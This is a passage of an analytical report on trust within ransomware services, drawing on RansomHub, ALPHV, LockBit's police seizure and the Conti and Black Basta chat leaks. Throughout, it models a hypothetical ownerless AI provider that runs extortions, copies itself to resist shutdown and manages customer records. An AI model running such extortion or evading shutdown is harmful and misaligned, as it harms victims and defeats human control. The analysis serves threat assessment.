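### Letting the customer hold the money

RansomHub changed who received the ransom first. Affiliates could collect it from the victim themselves and then pay the group a fixed 10% fee, as Searchlight Cyber's *RansomHub [offline]* explains. GuidePoint Security's *RansomSnub* describes another option, which was to split the payment between the affiliate and the group as it arrived. These terms may have helped RansomHub become the most prolific ransomware service of its time, but its low fee probably helped too.

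Paying the affiliate first leaves less to steal, because whoever receives the ransom can steal only the other side's share, and the operator's share is smaller. If a $22 million ransom is split 90% to the affiliate and 10% to the operator, an operator who receives it can steal $19.8 million, while an affiliate who receives it can steal $2.2 million. The affiliate would still lose access to the service if he cheated, so a much smaller amount of future business is enough to keep him honest.

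Before RansomHub, LockBit had long let its affiliates hold the money to remove their fear of not being paid in full, according to Analyst1's *Negotiating with LockBit*. LockBit and an affiliate still argued in public in early 2024 about how to split one payment, and Coveware thought the bad publicity probably cost the group far more than the disputed sum.

Escrow with several signatures also reduces the risk. The money goes to an address with three keys, held by the customer, the provider and a third party, and any two of them can release it. The provider cannot steal the money without the third party's help. The customer cannot withhold it alone either, which gives the provider an advantage over direct payment. But the third party must judge disputes and may take a bribe.

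Splitting the money when the victim pays needs no judge, because both sides have already agreed on the shares. Neither method works if the operator negotiates with the victim and secretly gives them a different payment address, so the affiliate has to control the conversation with the victim, or at least see it.

These payment terms did not protect affiliates against the collapse of RansomHub itself. Its leak site and negotiation chats went offline around the end of March 2025, without a public explanation. DragonForce, a rival, announced that RansomHub was moving to its servers, but GuidePoint Security could not tell whether this was a real merger, an offer or a taunt. Affiliates who had been promised stability were asking on RAMP what would happen to them.

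Some of them moved their negotiations with victims to other chat platforms, including those of other ransomware groups, without waiting for an answer. GuidePoint Security assumes that some had worked for those groups before or were working for them at the same time. Blackpoint Cyber's *Ransomhub Ransomware* gives several examples of such ties. An affiliate group called QuadSwitcher has links to both RansomHub and BianLian, and CosmicBeetle, which appears to be one person, has used RansomHub's software as well as its own.

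Using several providers limits what any one of them can steal or interrupt, but it also makes customers less dependent on each provider and so less afraid of losing access if they fail to pay. This would be a problem for an AI provider that let its customers collect the ransom, because its main sanction against a customer who cheated would be to stop working for him, and he might already have a replacement.

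### Drug markets that closed with the money

Ransomware has too few large providers for a statistical study of exit scams, but the online drug trade offers more cases. Its marketplaces hold buyers' payments in escrow until the goods arrive, so a marketplace's owners can steal from both buyers and sellers by shutting the site.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) examines 24 unexpected marketplace closures, some caused by police and others by scams. It uses records of 133 million Bitcoin transactions among 38 million users to find people who traded on another marketplace after their own closed. Most of these people went to a single surviving marketplace, usually the one with the most trade, and their spending and sales recovered quickly. The study followed people who moved, so it provides less evidence about how many gave up.

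Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2019) analysed more than 1.5 million sales in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*. They found that bad ratings reduced individual sellers' sales and drove some sellers out. They also examined the police seizure of the original Silk Road, the closure of its successor and the exit scam at Evolution, which was the market leader when its owners disappeared in 2015. They found no evidence that any of these closures deterred buyers or sellers from trading drugs online, and the trade continued to grow on new sites.

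Drug markets are an imperfect comparison with ransomware because a drug buyer usually risks the price of one order, while an affiliate can lose millions and can do more of the work himself if he no longer trusts a service. These differences may be why Coveware's *The organizational structure of ransomware threat actor groups is evolving* (2025) found more lasting damage, calling the ransomware-as-a-service model "irreversibly tarnished" a year after ALPHV's exit. But it also blamed lost anonymity and police action, and RansomHub had attracted many affiliates that same year with the same kind of service. Customers seem to have become more suspicious of the model without abandoning it.

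### A cheat with a new name

ALPHV's name was worthless after March 2024, but this hardly punished people who had already decided to stop using it. They may have abandoned earlier names too. ACSC (2022), from the Australian government's cyber security agency, cites reports that connect ALPHV to two earlier ransomware groups, DarkSide and BlackMatter. Dissent's source said that the group was already preparing to change its name again when notchy complained. Group-IB says analysts suspect that Cicada3301, a similar ransomware that appeared six months later, is ALPHV's successor. None of these links is certain, and an affiliate choosing a provider would have had even less evidence.

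If the operators could return under a new name, the earlier calculation overstates their loss. Suppose they went six months without income and then earned as much as before. They would have lost about $16 million on the 80% terms or $8 million on the 90% terms. Both are less than they gained by cheating notchy, even if police would never have caught them. On these assumptions, cheating was more profitable for ALPHV's operators than staying honest, however much they valued future income.

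This suggests that a customer can safely leave any provider only about as much money as it would cost the provider to start again. For a human group, starting again includes finding new affiliates and persuading them to trust it. Forums can make starting again harder, and some have tried. According to Rapid7, T1erOne, a forum that emerged after the seizure of RAMP, asks new members for proof of their activity elsewhere or an entry fee.

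An AI provider that already ran a second service under another name might move its business there within a month of an exit scam. The provider in the earlier example, with a 99% chance of surviving each month, would then lose about $100,000 by cheating instead of $4.9 million.

Customers would suspect even an honest AI provider, because they could not tell it from a cheat that had changed its name. It would probably have to accept terms like RansomHub's, under which customers pay a 10% fee after they receive the ransom. If the provider cost $20,000 a month to run, its customers would have to collect $200,000 in ransoms every month to cover that, twice as much as at ALPHV's old rate of 20%.

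## What did LockBit's customers learn when police seized its records?

Terms like RansomHub's protect a customer's money but do not limit what the provider knows about him. In February 2024, police took over LockBit, the largest ransomware service of 2023, and read two years of its records. Its affiliates then discovered how much their provider knew about them.

### How police took over the service

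In an operation called Cronos, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from nine other countries got into LockBit's network and investigated it before announcing anything, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. Europol, the EU's police agency, called it a "months-long operation" in a statement quoted by Dissent. The police announcements did not explain how they got in. LockBit's leader, known as LockBitSupp, blamed a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Other criminals pointed out that the flaw was more than six months old, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*.

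On the evening of 19 February, LockBit's sites stopped working for about an hour and came back showing a police notice. The next day the agency reopened the leak site in LockBit's own style. LockBit had used countdown timers when threatening to publish victims' files, and police now used the timers to announce arrests, criminal charges and findings from the records. They added material every day that week and then closed the site.

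Police also controlled the panel, the private website where affiliates built their attacks and negotiated with victims. An affiliate who logged in saw a message, addressed to his username, saying that police had his chats and "details of the victims you have attacked, the amount of money extorted" (quoted in TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*). The leak site showed screenshots of the panel, including the list of affiliates, as evidence that police had done more than deface a web page.

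The agency wanted these messages to drive customers away. Will Lyne, its head of cyber intelligence, said his team had looked for ways to undermine trust among LockBit's operators and users, according to SC Media UK's *44CON*. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports that the FBI shared that aim. LockBit could replace its servers, but it also needed affiliates willing to log in again.

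### What LockBit had kept

The agency later said it had obtained every affiliate's username, the Bitcoin addresses linked to victims' payments and to LockBit's cut, every negotiation chat and the details of every attack build. It could see which affiliate had attacked which victim, and the chats helped it identify affiliates who worked together.

Most of these records had an ordinary business purpose. LockBit took 20% of each ransom, so it had to know who had attacked whom and what the victim had paid. Trend Micro also noticed a field naming the existing affiliate who had referred a new one, which LockBit probably used to trace the source of any security problem. Police could use the same field to see which affiliates had vouched for others.

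LockBit had less excuse for keeping the files of victims who had paid to have them deleted. In ransom notes quoted in Martin's *LockBit held victims’ data even after receiving ransom payments to delete it*, the group argued that if it failed to delete data after a payment, "then nobody will pay us in the future". This is much the same argument as Klein and Leffler's, and it works only if people find out about the cheating. A victim can check whether the files open again, but not whether a copy remains on another server. Police found data from victims who had paid, and Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports that the panel recorded no deletions since 2022.

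Affiliates may not have known this either. When they negotiated with victims, they promised that stolen data would be deleted, but they had little way to check what LockBit did on its own systems. Any file LockBit failed to delete was evidence of an affiliate's crime, stored beside a record of who had committed it. The agency later told affiliates, "LockBit let you down".

LockBitSupp had also misled people about who else used the service. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, he apologised and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the affiliate stayed until the seizure, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

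LockBit's leader had denied working with Evil Corp, a Russian crime group under American sanctions since 2019. The seized records helped police identify the affiliate "Beverley" as Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, a senior member of Evil Corp. American companies could not lawfully pay Evil Corp, and a victim could not tell whether the person demanding money was Beverley. If victims had known that Ryzhenkov was an affiliate, every other affiliate might have found it harder to collect a ransom.

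### How many affiliates made money

The seized panel also gave an unusually full picture of a criminal provider's customers. The agency published these counts in May 2024:

| LockBit affiliates up to February 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified as using the service | 194 |
| Built attacks | 148 |
| Negotiated with victims | 119 |
| Negotiated, but apparently never received a ransom | 39 |
| Never negotiated, so apparently never received a ransom | 75 |

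The last two rows add up to as many as 114 affiliates who, according to the agency, paid thousands to join and earned nothing. That is 59% of the total, which leaves about 80 who may have received a ransom.

The true number of disappointed customers was probably a little lower. Trend Micro found six accounts on the affiliate list that LockBit had probably created to test other malware, and a few more that may also have been tests. Another 20 accounts dated from December 2023, so their owners had less than three months to earn anything. Those registrations coincided with the FBI's raid on ALPHV, when LockBitSupp was inviting ALPHV's affiliates to join him. Some of the new customers may have come from ALPHV, which police had also infiltrated.

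The panel held the same kinds of records on affiliates who had earned nothing as on those who had earned millions. A failed attack is still a crime, and the agency said it would pursue the unsuccessful affiliates too. Many affiliates therefore faced legal risk despite earning nothing from LockBit.

Most of the usernames, however, were common first names that affiliates were unlikely to have used on forums, so police had to combine them with payments, chats and other evidence to identify the affiliates. Identifying Ryzhenkov took months of work on the seized records, according to Computer Weekly's *Unmasked*. By October 2024, police had publicly named or arrested only a small fraction of the 194 affiliates. The others knew that police had their records but not whether anyone could connect those records to them.

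### What the exposure did to LockBit

By May 2024, LockBit's monthly attacks in the United Kingdom had fallen by 73%, and the agency counted only 69 active affiliates. The fall in affiliates may be due more to a purge by LockBitSupp than to customers losing trust. Trend Micro reports that after the seizure he searched the accounts for infiltrators and removed affiliates who had no ransom payments. If he removed all 114 of them, 80 affiliates would have remained, and only 11 more had to leave to reach 69.

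The attacks provide stronger evidence. Trend Micro found only one small cluster of new LockBit activity in the three weeks after the seizure, not counting attacks with a leaked version of the software. One victim in that period received a demand for just $2,800. LockBit's new leak site listed 95 victims, but more than two-thirds had been attacked before the seizure, and LockBit had copied others from rival groups. ALPHV had recovered much faster after the FBI raided it two months earlier. The FBI had offered ALPHV's victims a decryption tool, whereas Cronos exposed LockBit's affiliates.

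Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of losing servers and software. LockBit's reputation was also declining before the police seizure, because the forums XSS and Exploit had recently banned LockBitSupp, leaving him fewer places to reassure his customers. Lyne acknowledged that the agency found it hard to measure how criminals felt about a service.

Some reactions suggest lost trust. One broker who sold access to hacked networks announced that he would not deal with anyone from LockBit, though he may have been responding to an earlier complaint about an unpaid partner. Another filed a claim on RAMP for money he had lost in the disruption. Police hinted that LockBitSupp had been talking to them, and within an hour people on Telegram were calling him an informer.

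After the seizure, LockBitSupp began to demand a deposit from new affiliates. This gave him some protection against police infiltrators, but affiliates now had to trust him with money just after he had lost control of their records. According to Sophos, the agency later accepted that many affiliates had probably moved to other services. They had reason to avoid LockBit, but there is no evidence that they expected other providers to keep fewer records.

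### The second leak

LockBit opened a new panel on 18 December 2024. On 7 May 2025, an unknown intruder replaced the group's web pages with a message telling readers not to commit crimes and attached a copy of the panel's database. TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise* notes that a similar message had recently appeared on the site of another ransomware group, Everest. LockBit said that the intruder had reached only a "light panel" and that no decryption programs or data stolen from companies were affected.

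The database still held a great deal about LockBit's customers. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) examined its 14 tables, which included 75 user accounts, 208 negotiation chats, details of attack builds and a log of each affiliate's login times. LockBit had stored the users' passwords in plain text, and some accounts also had a Tox chat address. Ten months after police showed affiliates what the first panel held, LockBit had opened another that kept much of the same information and protected it badly.

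Castaño and colleagues also showed how investigators can use such records to trace a customer's money. In the chats, they found 19 Bitcoin addresses that had received funds, and they followed the payments. In 16 cases, between 19% and 20% went to an address that LockBit controlled. The rest probably went to the affiliate. In seven of the 11 cases where the researchers traced that remainder furthest, it reached one of two addresses belonging to cryptocurrency exchanges. Exchanges often check their customers' identities, so police who start from a chat log may be able to get a name from them.

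Some affiliates had added to the danger by revealing their pasts in chats. One, arguing with a victim's negotiator, said he had come from another group and gave the identity he had used on a criminal forum. Another said he had moved to LockBit from RansomHub and brought the victim's data with him. A provider could have chosen not to keep these messages, though it could hardly have stopped customers from writing them.

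LockBit now seemed to be serving a different kind of customer. It had labelled 62 of the 75 users "newbie", and joining the new scheme cost $777, whereas earlier affiliates had paid thousands. Castaño and colleagues infer from similar usernames that at least seven people had returned from the panel that police seized. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware* reports that only 44 accounts had produced ransomware and that only seven seemed to be carrying out attacks when the intruder copied the data. Ransom demands were often below $20,000.

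There were exceptions. TRM Labs estimates that an affiliate called Swan earned $1.6 million, while JamesCraig, also among the five most active in the chats, earned about $1,324. But the general pattern fits the view that exposure mainly drives away experienced criminals, who have more to lose and other services to choose from. If so, a provider with a record of leaks would be left with customers who bring in little money.

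### LockBit by late 2026

LockBit lost almost 80% of its revenue after Cronos, according to figures from the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis cited by Castaño and colleagues. But by late 2026 it was running a new version, LockBit 5.0, and researchers quoted in ITPro's *5 RaaS groups that should be on businesses’ radars* ranked it roughly fourth among ransomware groups over the previous year. The Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Cyber Alert As MPCERT Issues High-Level Security Advisory* reports that an attack on a government computer in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh prompted an official warning.

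LockBit remains much smaller than it was in 2023, when it carried out at least a quarter of all ransomware attacks. RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page that tracks the group's leak site, counted 18 new victims in the 30 days to 22 August 2026. SafePay, the most active group in May 2026, claimed 70 that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SafePay Has Compromised 600 Critical Infrastructure Victims Worldwide*. Both figures are the groups' own claims, and LockBit has inflated its numbers before.

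Two exposures in 15 months therefore ended LockBit's lead, but it still had customers. Some affiliates may have accepted the risk because police had arrested so few of the original 194. Others may have been too inexperienced to get into a better service. LockBitSupp also remained free to rebuild, although police had named him as Dmitry Khoroshev in May 2024 and the United States had offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

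### What an AI provider would know

An AI provider could endanger its customers in the same way without intending to inform on them, and it would probably hold more information about them than LockBit did. LockBit's affiliates carried out the break-ins themselves, so the panel mostly recorded the software they built, their negotiations and their payments. An agent that did the whole job would also have the customer's instructions in his own words, the passwords it had stolen and a history of each step, so police who seized its memory might find a nearly complete account of the crime.

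| What the provider would hold | Why it would need it | How long it would need it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's instructions | To know the target and the terms | Until the job ends |
| Notes on the attack so far | To continue a task that lasts for days | Until the job ends |
| Victims' files and decryption keys | To extort a payment, then restore the files | Until the victim pays or the provider gives up |
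| Payment history | To divide ransoms and manage subscriptions | As long as the customer has an account |
| Chats and referrals | To settle disputes and look for infiltrators | As long as either could arise |
| Lessons from earlier jobs | To improve its methods | Indefinitely |

The provider could not do long tasks without the records in the first two rows. It could eventually delete much of the rest, but each deletion would have a drawback. Without old chats, it could not defend itself if a customer complained to a forum's administrator that it had cheated. Without referral records, it would find it harder to trace an infiltrator. It might keep general lessons from a job and delete the details, though a useful lesson about one company's network could still identify the victim.

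Customers could not check whether a provider had deleted its records, so they could do little to reward one that did. LockBit's victims had the same problem with their stolen data. A cautious customer would assume that any provider kept everything, so an honest provider could not easily charge more for deleting records. Records of payments to LockBitSupp were evidence against him as well as his affiliates, but an ownerless AI would not even share its customers' legal danger.

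Deletion also offers limited protection against police who watch in secret. Suppose a provider gains ten new customers each month and each stays for one month. If it keeps every record, a seizure after two years exposes about 240 customers. If it deletes each customer's records when they leave, a sudden seizure exposes only ten. But police who had read the agent's memory for six months before the seizure would have records on about 70. Encryption would not prevent this, because the agent has to read its own memory while it works.

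A Level 3 agent's ability to copy itself makes it hard to shut down, but would also give police more places to find its records. If every copy has the full customer list, police need to seize only one to obtain it. The provider could divide the list among the copies, but then losing a machine might mean losing some customers' accounts, along with any money owed to them.

Customers also have reason to worry about poor security. In 2026, PYMNTS reported that some people who direct AI hacking agents had left their control panels open to outsiders. An AI provider might protect its records better than they or LockBit did, but its customers would have to trust that it does.

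How much the service needed to know would depend on what it sold. A provider that supplied a single tool for customers to run on their own computers might need little more than proof of payment. One that handled an entire extortion would need almost everything in the table. This second kind of service would be most valuable to customers with few skills, who would have to give it the most evidence against themselves.

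## Why did insiders leak the Conti and Black Basta chats, and what followed?

Police had to break into LockBit to read its records, but leakers published the internal messages of other ransomware groups. The two largest leaks exposed Conti in February 2022 and Black Basta in February 2025. The person who leaked Conti's chats was probably an outsider, and nobody has publicly identified Black Basta's leaker. Many accounts nevertheless treat both leaks as the work of insiders, which would suggest that an ownerless AI provider is safer to deal with because it has no employees.

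### Who leaked Conti's chats

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its "full support" for the Russian government. It soon softened the statement, but Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* reports that many people were still angry. According to SecurityWeek, LockBit, which had members in both Russia and Ukraine, declared itself neutral.

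On 27 February, a Twitter account called ContiLeaks began publishing Conti's files. The first batch contained 60,694 messages, according to Security Affairs, and more followed. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) counts 168,624 messages from the group's main chat server, sent between June 2020 and February 2022, and another 88,110 from a second chat system. The messages from the main server have a gap of about ten weeks from mid-November 2020. The account also released source code, which let other criminals copy Conti's software.

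Early reports disagreed about who leaked the Conti chats. The Record's *Conti ransomware gang chats leaked by pro-Ukraine member* attributed the leak to a Ukrainian member of the gang. Alex Holden of Hold Security said the leaker was a researcher with access to Conti's systems, according to ITPro's *Conti ransomware gang data leaked by Ukrainian cyber researcher*.

CNN then interviewed the leaker. Lyngaas's *‘I can fight with a keyboard’* calls him by a pseudonym, Danylo, and describes him as a Ukrainian researcher who had studied cybercrime for years. CNN saw evidence that he had access to the ContiLeaks account, and independent experts confirmed that the data came from the hackers. The rest of his story depends on his word. He said he first got into the group's systems in 2016, had passed information to European police for years, and was asked by an FBI agent to stop leaking. The FBI declined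 to comment.

On this account, Danylo watched Conti quietly for about six years and published the chats only when the group sided with Russia. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the leak to "an apparent insider".

An affiliate called m1Geelka, one of Conti's customers, had already posted the group's training manuals and the addresses of some of its attack servers on the forum XSS in August 2021. Gray and colleagues describe him as disgruntled.

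### What the messages showed

Conti had more than 100 salaried employees, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Criminologists at Deakin University in Australia worked out the jobs of 104 of the roughly 450 people in the chats, according to Patrick's summary in *Conti leaks*. They found that a chief executive known as Stern had three senior managers under him and four middle managers below them, and that six people handled recruitment and new staff.

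Most employees earned modest wages. A manager called mango sent Stern a monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. Patrick puts typical pay at $10,000 to $20,000 a month, but that is hard to reconcile with the budget or with mango's remark that job adverts offered $2,000. People replying to the adverts complained that Conti was recruiting "galley slaves". Managers could earn much more. Gray and colleagues traced $1.2 million to Bitcoin addresses that a manager called tramp appeared to own.

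Some Conti recruits did not know they were working for criminals. The group advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and new workers asked why it paid them in cryptocurrency and would not tell them its name. Managers lied or gave vague answers. Any of these workers might have had a reason to expose the group once they learned the truth.

The chats also show day-to-day disorganisation and fear of arrest. In November 2021, an employee called Carter reported that the fund for servers and subscriptions was empty and asked for $960 to cover the next renewals. According to Binary Defense, in May 2021 members discussed paying a $10,000 retainer to a lawyer for Alla Witte, an alleged developer. Paying for her defence could also have given her a reason not to talk.

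These problems do not show that the staff were close to revolt. *Decomposing culture within threat actor groups*, an academic study of the chats, finds that the group's most prominent traits were collectivism and high power distance (acceptance of large differences in rank).

Most members also had little to reveal. Cornell and colleagues found that the median user wrote to only two others over the whole period. The busiest members were easy to observe throughout, while peripheral members came and went. Danylo could publish so much because he had gained access to the server that held everyone's messages.

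### What happened to Conti

Conti began taking down its exposed servers by 2 March and had resumed normal operations a week later, according to Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). It then attacked the government of Costa Rica. In May, the United States offered up to $10 million for information about its leaders, and by mid-year the group had stopped operating under that name.

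The leak probably contributed to this, but the reward and the declaration of support for Russia might have too. The declaration may have made victims more afraid that paying would break sanctions. Some of Conti's members reappeared in Black Basta. ISMS.online's *How ransomware became a business resilience problem* traces another extortion group, Karakurt, back to Conti.

Police and security experts disagreed about whether the leak had helped them. One American official told CNN it was "reckless", because covert access would have been more useful than publicity. John Fokker, a former Dutch police investigator, thought the files contained enough to charge key members. Patrick reports that German police later said the chats helped them identify Stern as Vitaly Kovalev, a Russian, which partly supports Fokker's view.

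The link is less clear in other cases. In February 2023, the United States and Britain sanctioned seven members of Trickbot, a malware group closely connected to Conti. All seven appear in the Conti chats, but that does not prove that either government relied on the chats. A Ukrainian named Lytvynenko later pleaded guilty to conspiracy over Conti's attacks. Feedbagel's *Ukrainian pleads guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in Conti ransomware attacks* says that he had worked on malware for the group, but does not mention the chats.

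The public measures targeted people who ran the service. The United States named five aliases when it asked for information in August 2022, and the sanctions covered seven more people. Gray and colleagues list all 12 as managers, developers or specialists, such as a negotiator and a money launderer, and none as an affiliate. Affiliates were also harder to study, because users with few contacts left too few messages to show what they did.

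### Black Basta's collapse came first

On 11 February 2025, someone using the name ExploitWhispers published about 197,000 messages from 80 of Black Basta's chatrooms. *Black Basta exposed* (Dissent, 2025) takes these figures from the intelligence firm Intel 471. The messages ran from 18 September 2023 to 28 September 2024, so the newest was more than four months old when it was published.

The Black Basta leaker claimed to be responding to the group's attacks on Russian banks, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked Black Basta Ransomware Chat Logs Reveal Inner Workings and Internal Conflicts* (2025). Such attacks could have endangered every member by giving Russian police a reason to act. But analysts quoted by Communications of the ACM could not confirm that the attacks took place.

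It is also unclear whether the leaker belonged to the group. CPO Magazine calls the leaker a disgruntled member, but TechSpot's *Black Basta ransomware group secrets exposed massive leak* says the leaker could have been an outsider who got into the chats.

Members complained about low pay and bad leadership, according to DomainTools' *Hacked Chats & Telecom Takedowns* (2025). The security firm PRODAFT said that some operators had collected ransoms without providing a working decryption tool. It blamed much of the group's internal conflict on a member called Tramp.

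Black Basta's decline began before its chats leaked. The group last listed a victim on 11 January, a month before the chats appeared, and PRODAFT said it had been mostly inactive since the start of the year. Key members had reportedly moved to the groups Cactus and Akira. The evidence for the move to Cactus includes its use of the same remote-access tool as Black Basta. Black Basta had lasted less than three years and had taken at least $107 million by the end of 2023.

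The chats also led researchers to name Oleg Nefedov as the group's alleged boss. One of his aliases was Trump, and he had reportedly worked for Conti. If he is also the "tramp" of the Conti chats, as the similar aliases and his reported history suggest, neither the first leak nor the American reward stopped him from leading another large group.

### Later leaks

In 2025, an anonymous person called GangExposed published names, photographs and chats of alleged Conti and Trickbot members. The leaker told The Register that the aim was to rid society of criminals, according to ITPro. TechNadu's *Notorious Conti and Trickbot Ransomware Operators Exposed in Massive Data Leak* reports that some analysts suspected the leaker was a former member, but this was speculation.

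The most useful recent case for judging an AI provider is The Gentlemen, a ransomware service that grew out of a dispute with Qilin, another such service. On 4 May 2026, its administrator admitted that someone had leaked an internal database. A day later, a seller asked $10,000 for the data, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). The seller claimed to have about 16 gigabytes. Check Point Research obtained only 44 megabytes, which contained chats between nine accounts about victims, payments and the division of work.

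The leak probably came through 4VPS, a Russian company that hosted some of The Gentlemen's servers. *A ransomware group's backend was leaked because their hosting provider got hacked* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that 4VPS had disclosed a breach two days before the administrator's admission. The Gentlemen then confirmed that 4VPS hosted part of its infrastructure. According to SOCRadar, 4VPS denied that the attack had affected client data, and Check Point considers the connection only likely.

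In the chats, members of The Gentlemen also learned from an earlier leak, discussing a technique from Black Basta's messages. They judged rival services partly by whether those services paid reliably, and the administrator said he would choose only two of them. A leak can therefore help some customers compare providers while putting others at risk.

In June, Krebs on Security's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group 'The Gentlemen?'* (2026) named a man from the Russian city of Izhevsk as the group's administrator. The leak had shown which account ran the service, but the name came from old forum registrations and a phone number. This is a journalist's identification, not a criminal charge. The Gentlemen was still the second most active ransomware group by number of victims that month.

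One of its affiliates, a man called Azazel, left several terabytes of stolen data on two unprotected servers, which researchers described in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds*. Azazel had set up his own leak site and kept ransoms without paying the operator its share. An affiliate who keeps the stolen data himself, as notchy did, can also expose it through carelessness.

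Another leak that month purportedly contained the files of Luna Moth, a group that talks victims into giving it remote access to their computers. Researchers have not confirmed that the files are genuine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings*.

| Leak | Who released it | Apparent or stated motive |
|---|---|---|
| Conti's manuals, August 2021 | An affiliate | A grievance against the group |
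| Conti's chats, February 2022 | Probably an outside researcher | Anger at its support for Russia |
| Black Basta's chats, February 2025 | Unknown | Claimed attacks on Russian banks |
| LockBit's second panel, May 2025 | An unknown intruder | Left a message against crime |
| The Gentlemen's chats, May 2026 | An unknown seller, probably after a breach at a hosting company | Money |
| Luna Moth's alleged files, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

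### Would a provider with no staff be safer?

The published leaks give little reason to think that removing staff would remove most of the danger of betrayal. An AI provider would have no badly paid programmer to publish its chats and no Ukrainian employee to object to its politics, but there is no firm evidence that a salaried employee was responsible for any of the leaks in the table. Some of the unknown leakers may have been employees, however, and staff who talk privately to police leave no public trace.

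Replacing a provider's employees with an AI might reduce the risk of leaks. Suppose a provider has 80 employees and 20 customers, and each has an independent 0.1% chance (an invented rate) of leaking something in any month. The chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. Without the employees, it falls to about 21%, but if the service then grows to 200 customers, it rises to about 91%. A service able to grow without hiring could therefore replace the risk from staff with a risk from customers.

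A leak by a customer would usually reveal less than one by an employee who manages the servers, because the employee might copy everything while the customer may know only about his own jobs. If customers deal only with the AI and never with one another, none of them can name the rest. This is an advantage over The Gentlemen, whose affiliates often worked together and shared the proceeds.

A hosting provider is more dangerous because it may have access to the whole record. If Check Point is right about 4VPS, the leak needed no help from anyone inside The Gentlemen, and an AI provider on the same servers would have been just as exposed. Hosts willing to serve criminals also attract police and rival gangs, so their customers' records might be especially at risk.

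Money handlers would know less about an AI provider than they did about Conti. Cryptocurrency addresses in the Conti chats sent $4.3 million to the exchange Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, and both check their customers' identities. Much of this money was probably wages. An AI has no wages to pay, and if its hosts accept cryptocurrency, it may never need cash. But its customers would still want to spend their share, and police could trace them through exchanges, as they could trace LockBit's affiliates.

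An AI provider could still make political enemies. It might never declare support for a government, but it could anger someone by attacking a hospital or bank they cared about. Danylo was angry with Conti even though he did not work for it, and if his account is true, Conti failed to remove him for six years. An AI might monitor its systems more closely, but no one has tested this against a patient intruder.

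The absence of staff also changes whom a leak would hurt. Much of the Conti record concerned wages, recruitment and daily operations, and the public measures that followed targeted the people who did that work. An ownerless AI would produce fewer such messages. Unless a developer was secretly taking a share, most of the people in its records would be customers and victims, and police seeking arrests would start with the customers.

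## Do bounties and leniency lead criminals to betray their providers?

The people who leaked the Conti and Black Basta chats said they were responding to what the groups had done. Governments try to encourage betrayal by offering rewards for information about ransomware groups and lighter punishment to criminals who testify against their partners. Both methods rely on police having somebody to arrest, which may not be the case with an ownerless AI provider.

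### What the American rewards pay for

In May 2022, the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information that identified or located a leader of the Conti group. It also offered up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of anyone, in any country, who conspired or tried to take part in a Conti attack, so this offer covered affiliates. The department's spokesman, Ned Price, announced both rewards in *Reward Offers for Information to Bring Conti Ransomware Variant Co-Conspirators to Justice* (2022).

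The department later offered the same amounts for ALPHV's leaders and participants, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. State Department combats cybercrime with million-dollar reward offers*. Its $10 million reward for LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, covered only information leading to his arrest or conviction, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Under these terms, a server's location or a Bitcoin address can earn a reward only if it helps to identify, find or convict a person.

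A reward does not protect an affiliate who names his operator from prosecution, so he would need a separate agreement with prosecutors to avoid being charged himself. The government has tried to reduce other risks. In July 2021, the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme announced a dark-web channel for tips about cyber attackers and said it might pay in cryptocurrency, as Fortune (2021) reported.

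There is no public record of a payment for information about the leaders of Conti, ALPHV or LockBit. This is only weak evidence that nobody has been paid, because reward programmes may keep payments secret to protect their sources. But the best-known identifications have other explanations. German police credited the leaked chats with helping them identify Stern, a leader of Conti, and the operation against LockBit uncovered Khoroshev's name before the reward was offered.

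The rewards are large compared with what most affiliates earn. According to the US Justice Department's indictment of Khoroshev (2024), LockBit extorted at least about $500 million, and he received at least $100 million of it. Of LockBit's affiliates, 114 apparently earned nothing. If the other roughly 80, who may have received a ransom, shared the remaining $400 million equally, each got about $5 million. The true average may be lower, since the total goes back to 2020 and some early affiliates may be missing from the count.

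Affiliates probably had a reason to inform on Khoroshev but no information to sell. According to the National Crime Agency, he had himself offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, which suggests he was confident that his customers did not know it. He knew more about them than they knew about him. The indictment alleges that he monitored their negotiations and sometimes demanded their identity documents, which he kept on his servers.

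### The informant who applied for a job

The FBI's source inside ALPHV was an existing informant who joined the group, not an affiliate who betrayed it. According to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023), the source was already helping regularly with cybercrime investigations when they answered an advertisement for affiliates on a public forum. An ALPHV member asked the source about breaking into networks, was satisfied with the answers and sent them a login for the affiliate panel.

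Agents then obtained a warrant, logged in and studied how the panel worked. The FBI also collected 946 pairs of cryptographic keys for ALPHV's websites, which let their holder control what visitors see. The Record notes that it is unclear from the application how the FBI got the keys, so the source may have supplied little more than the ability to view the panel.

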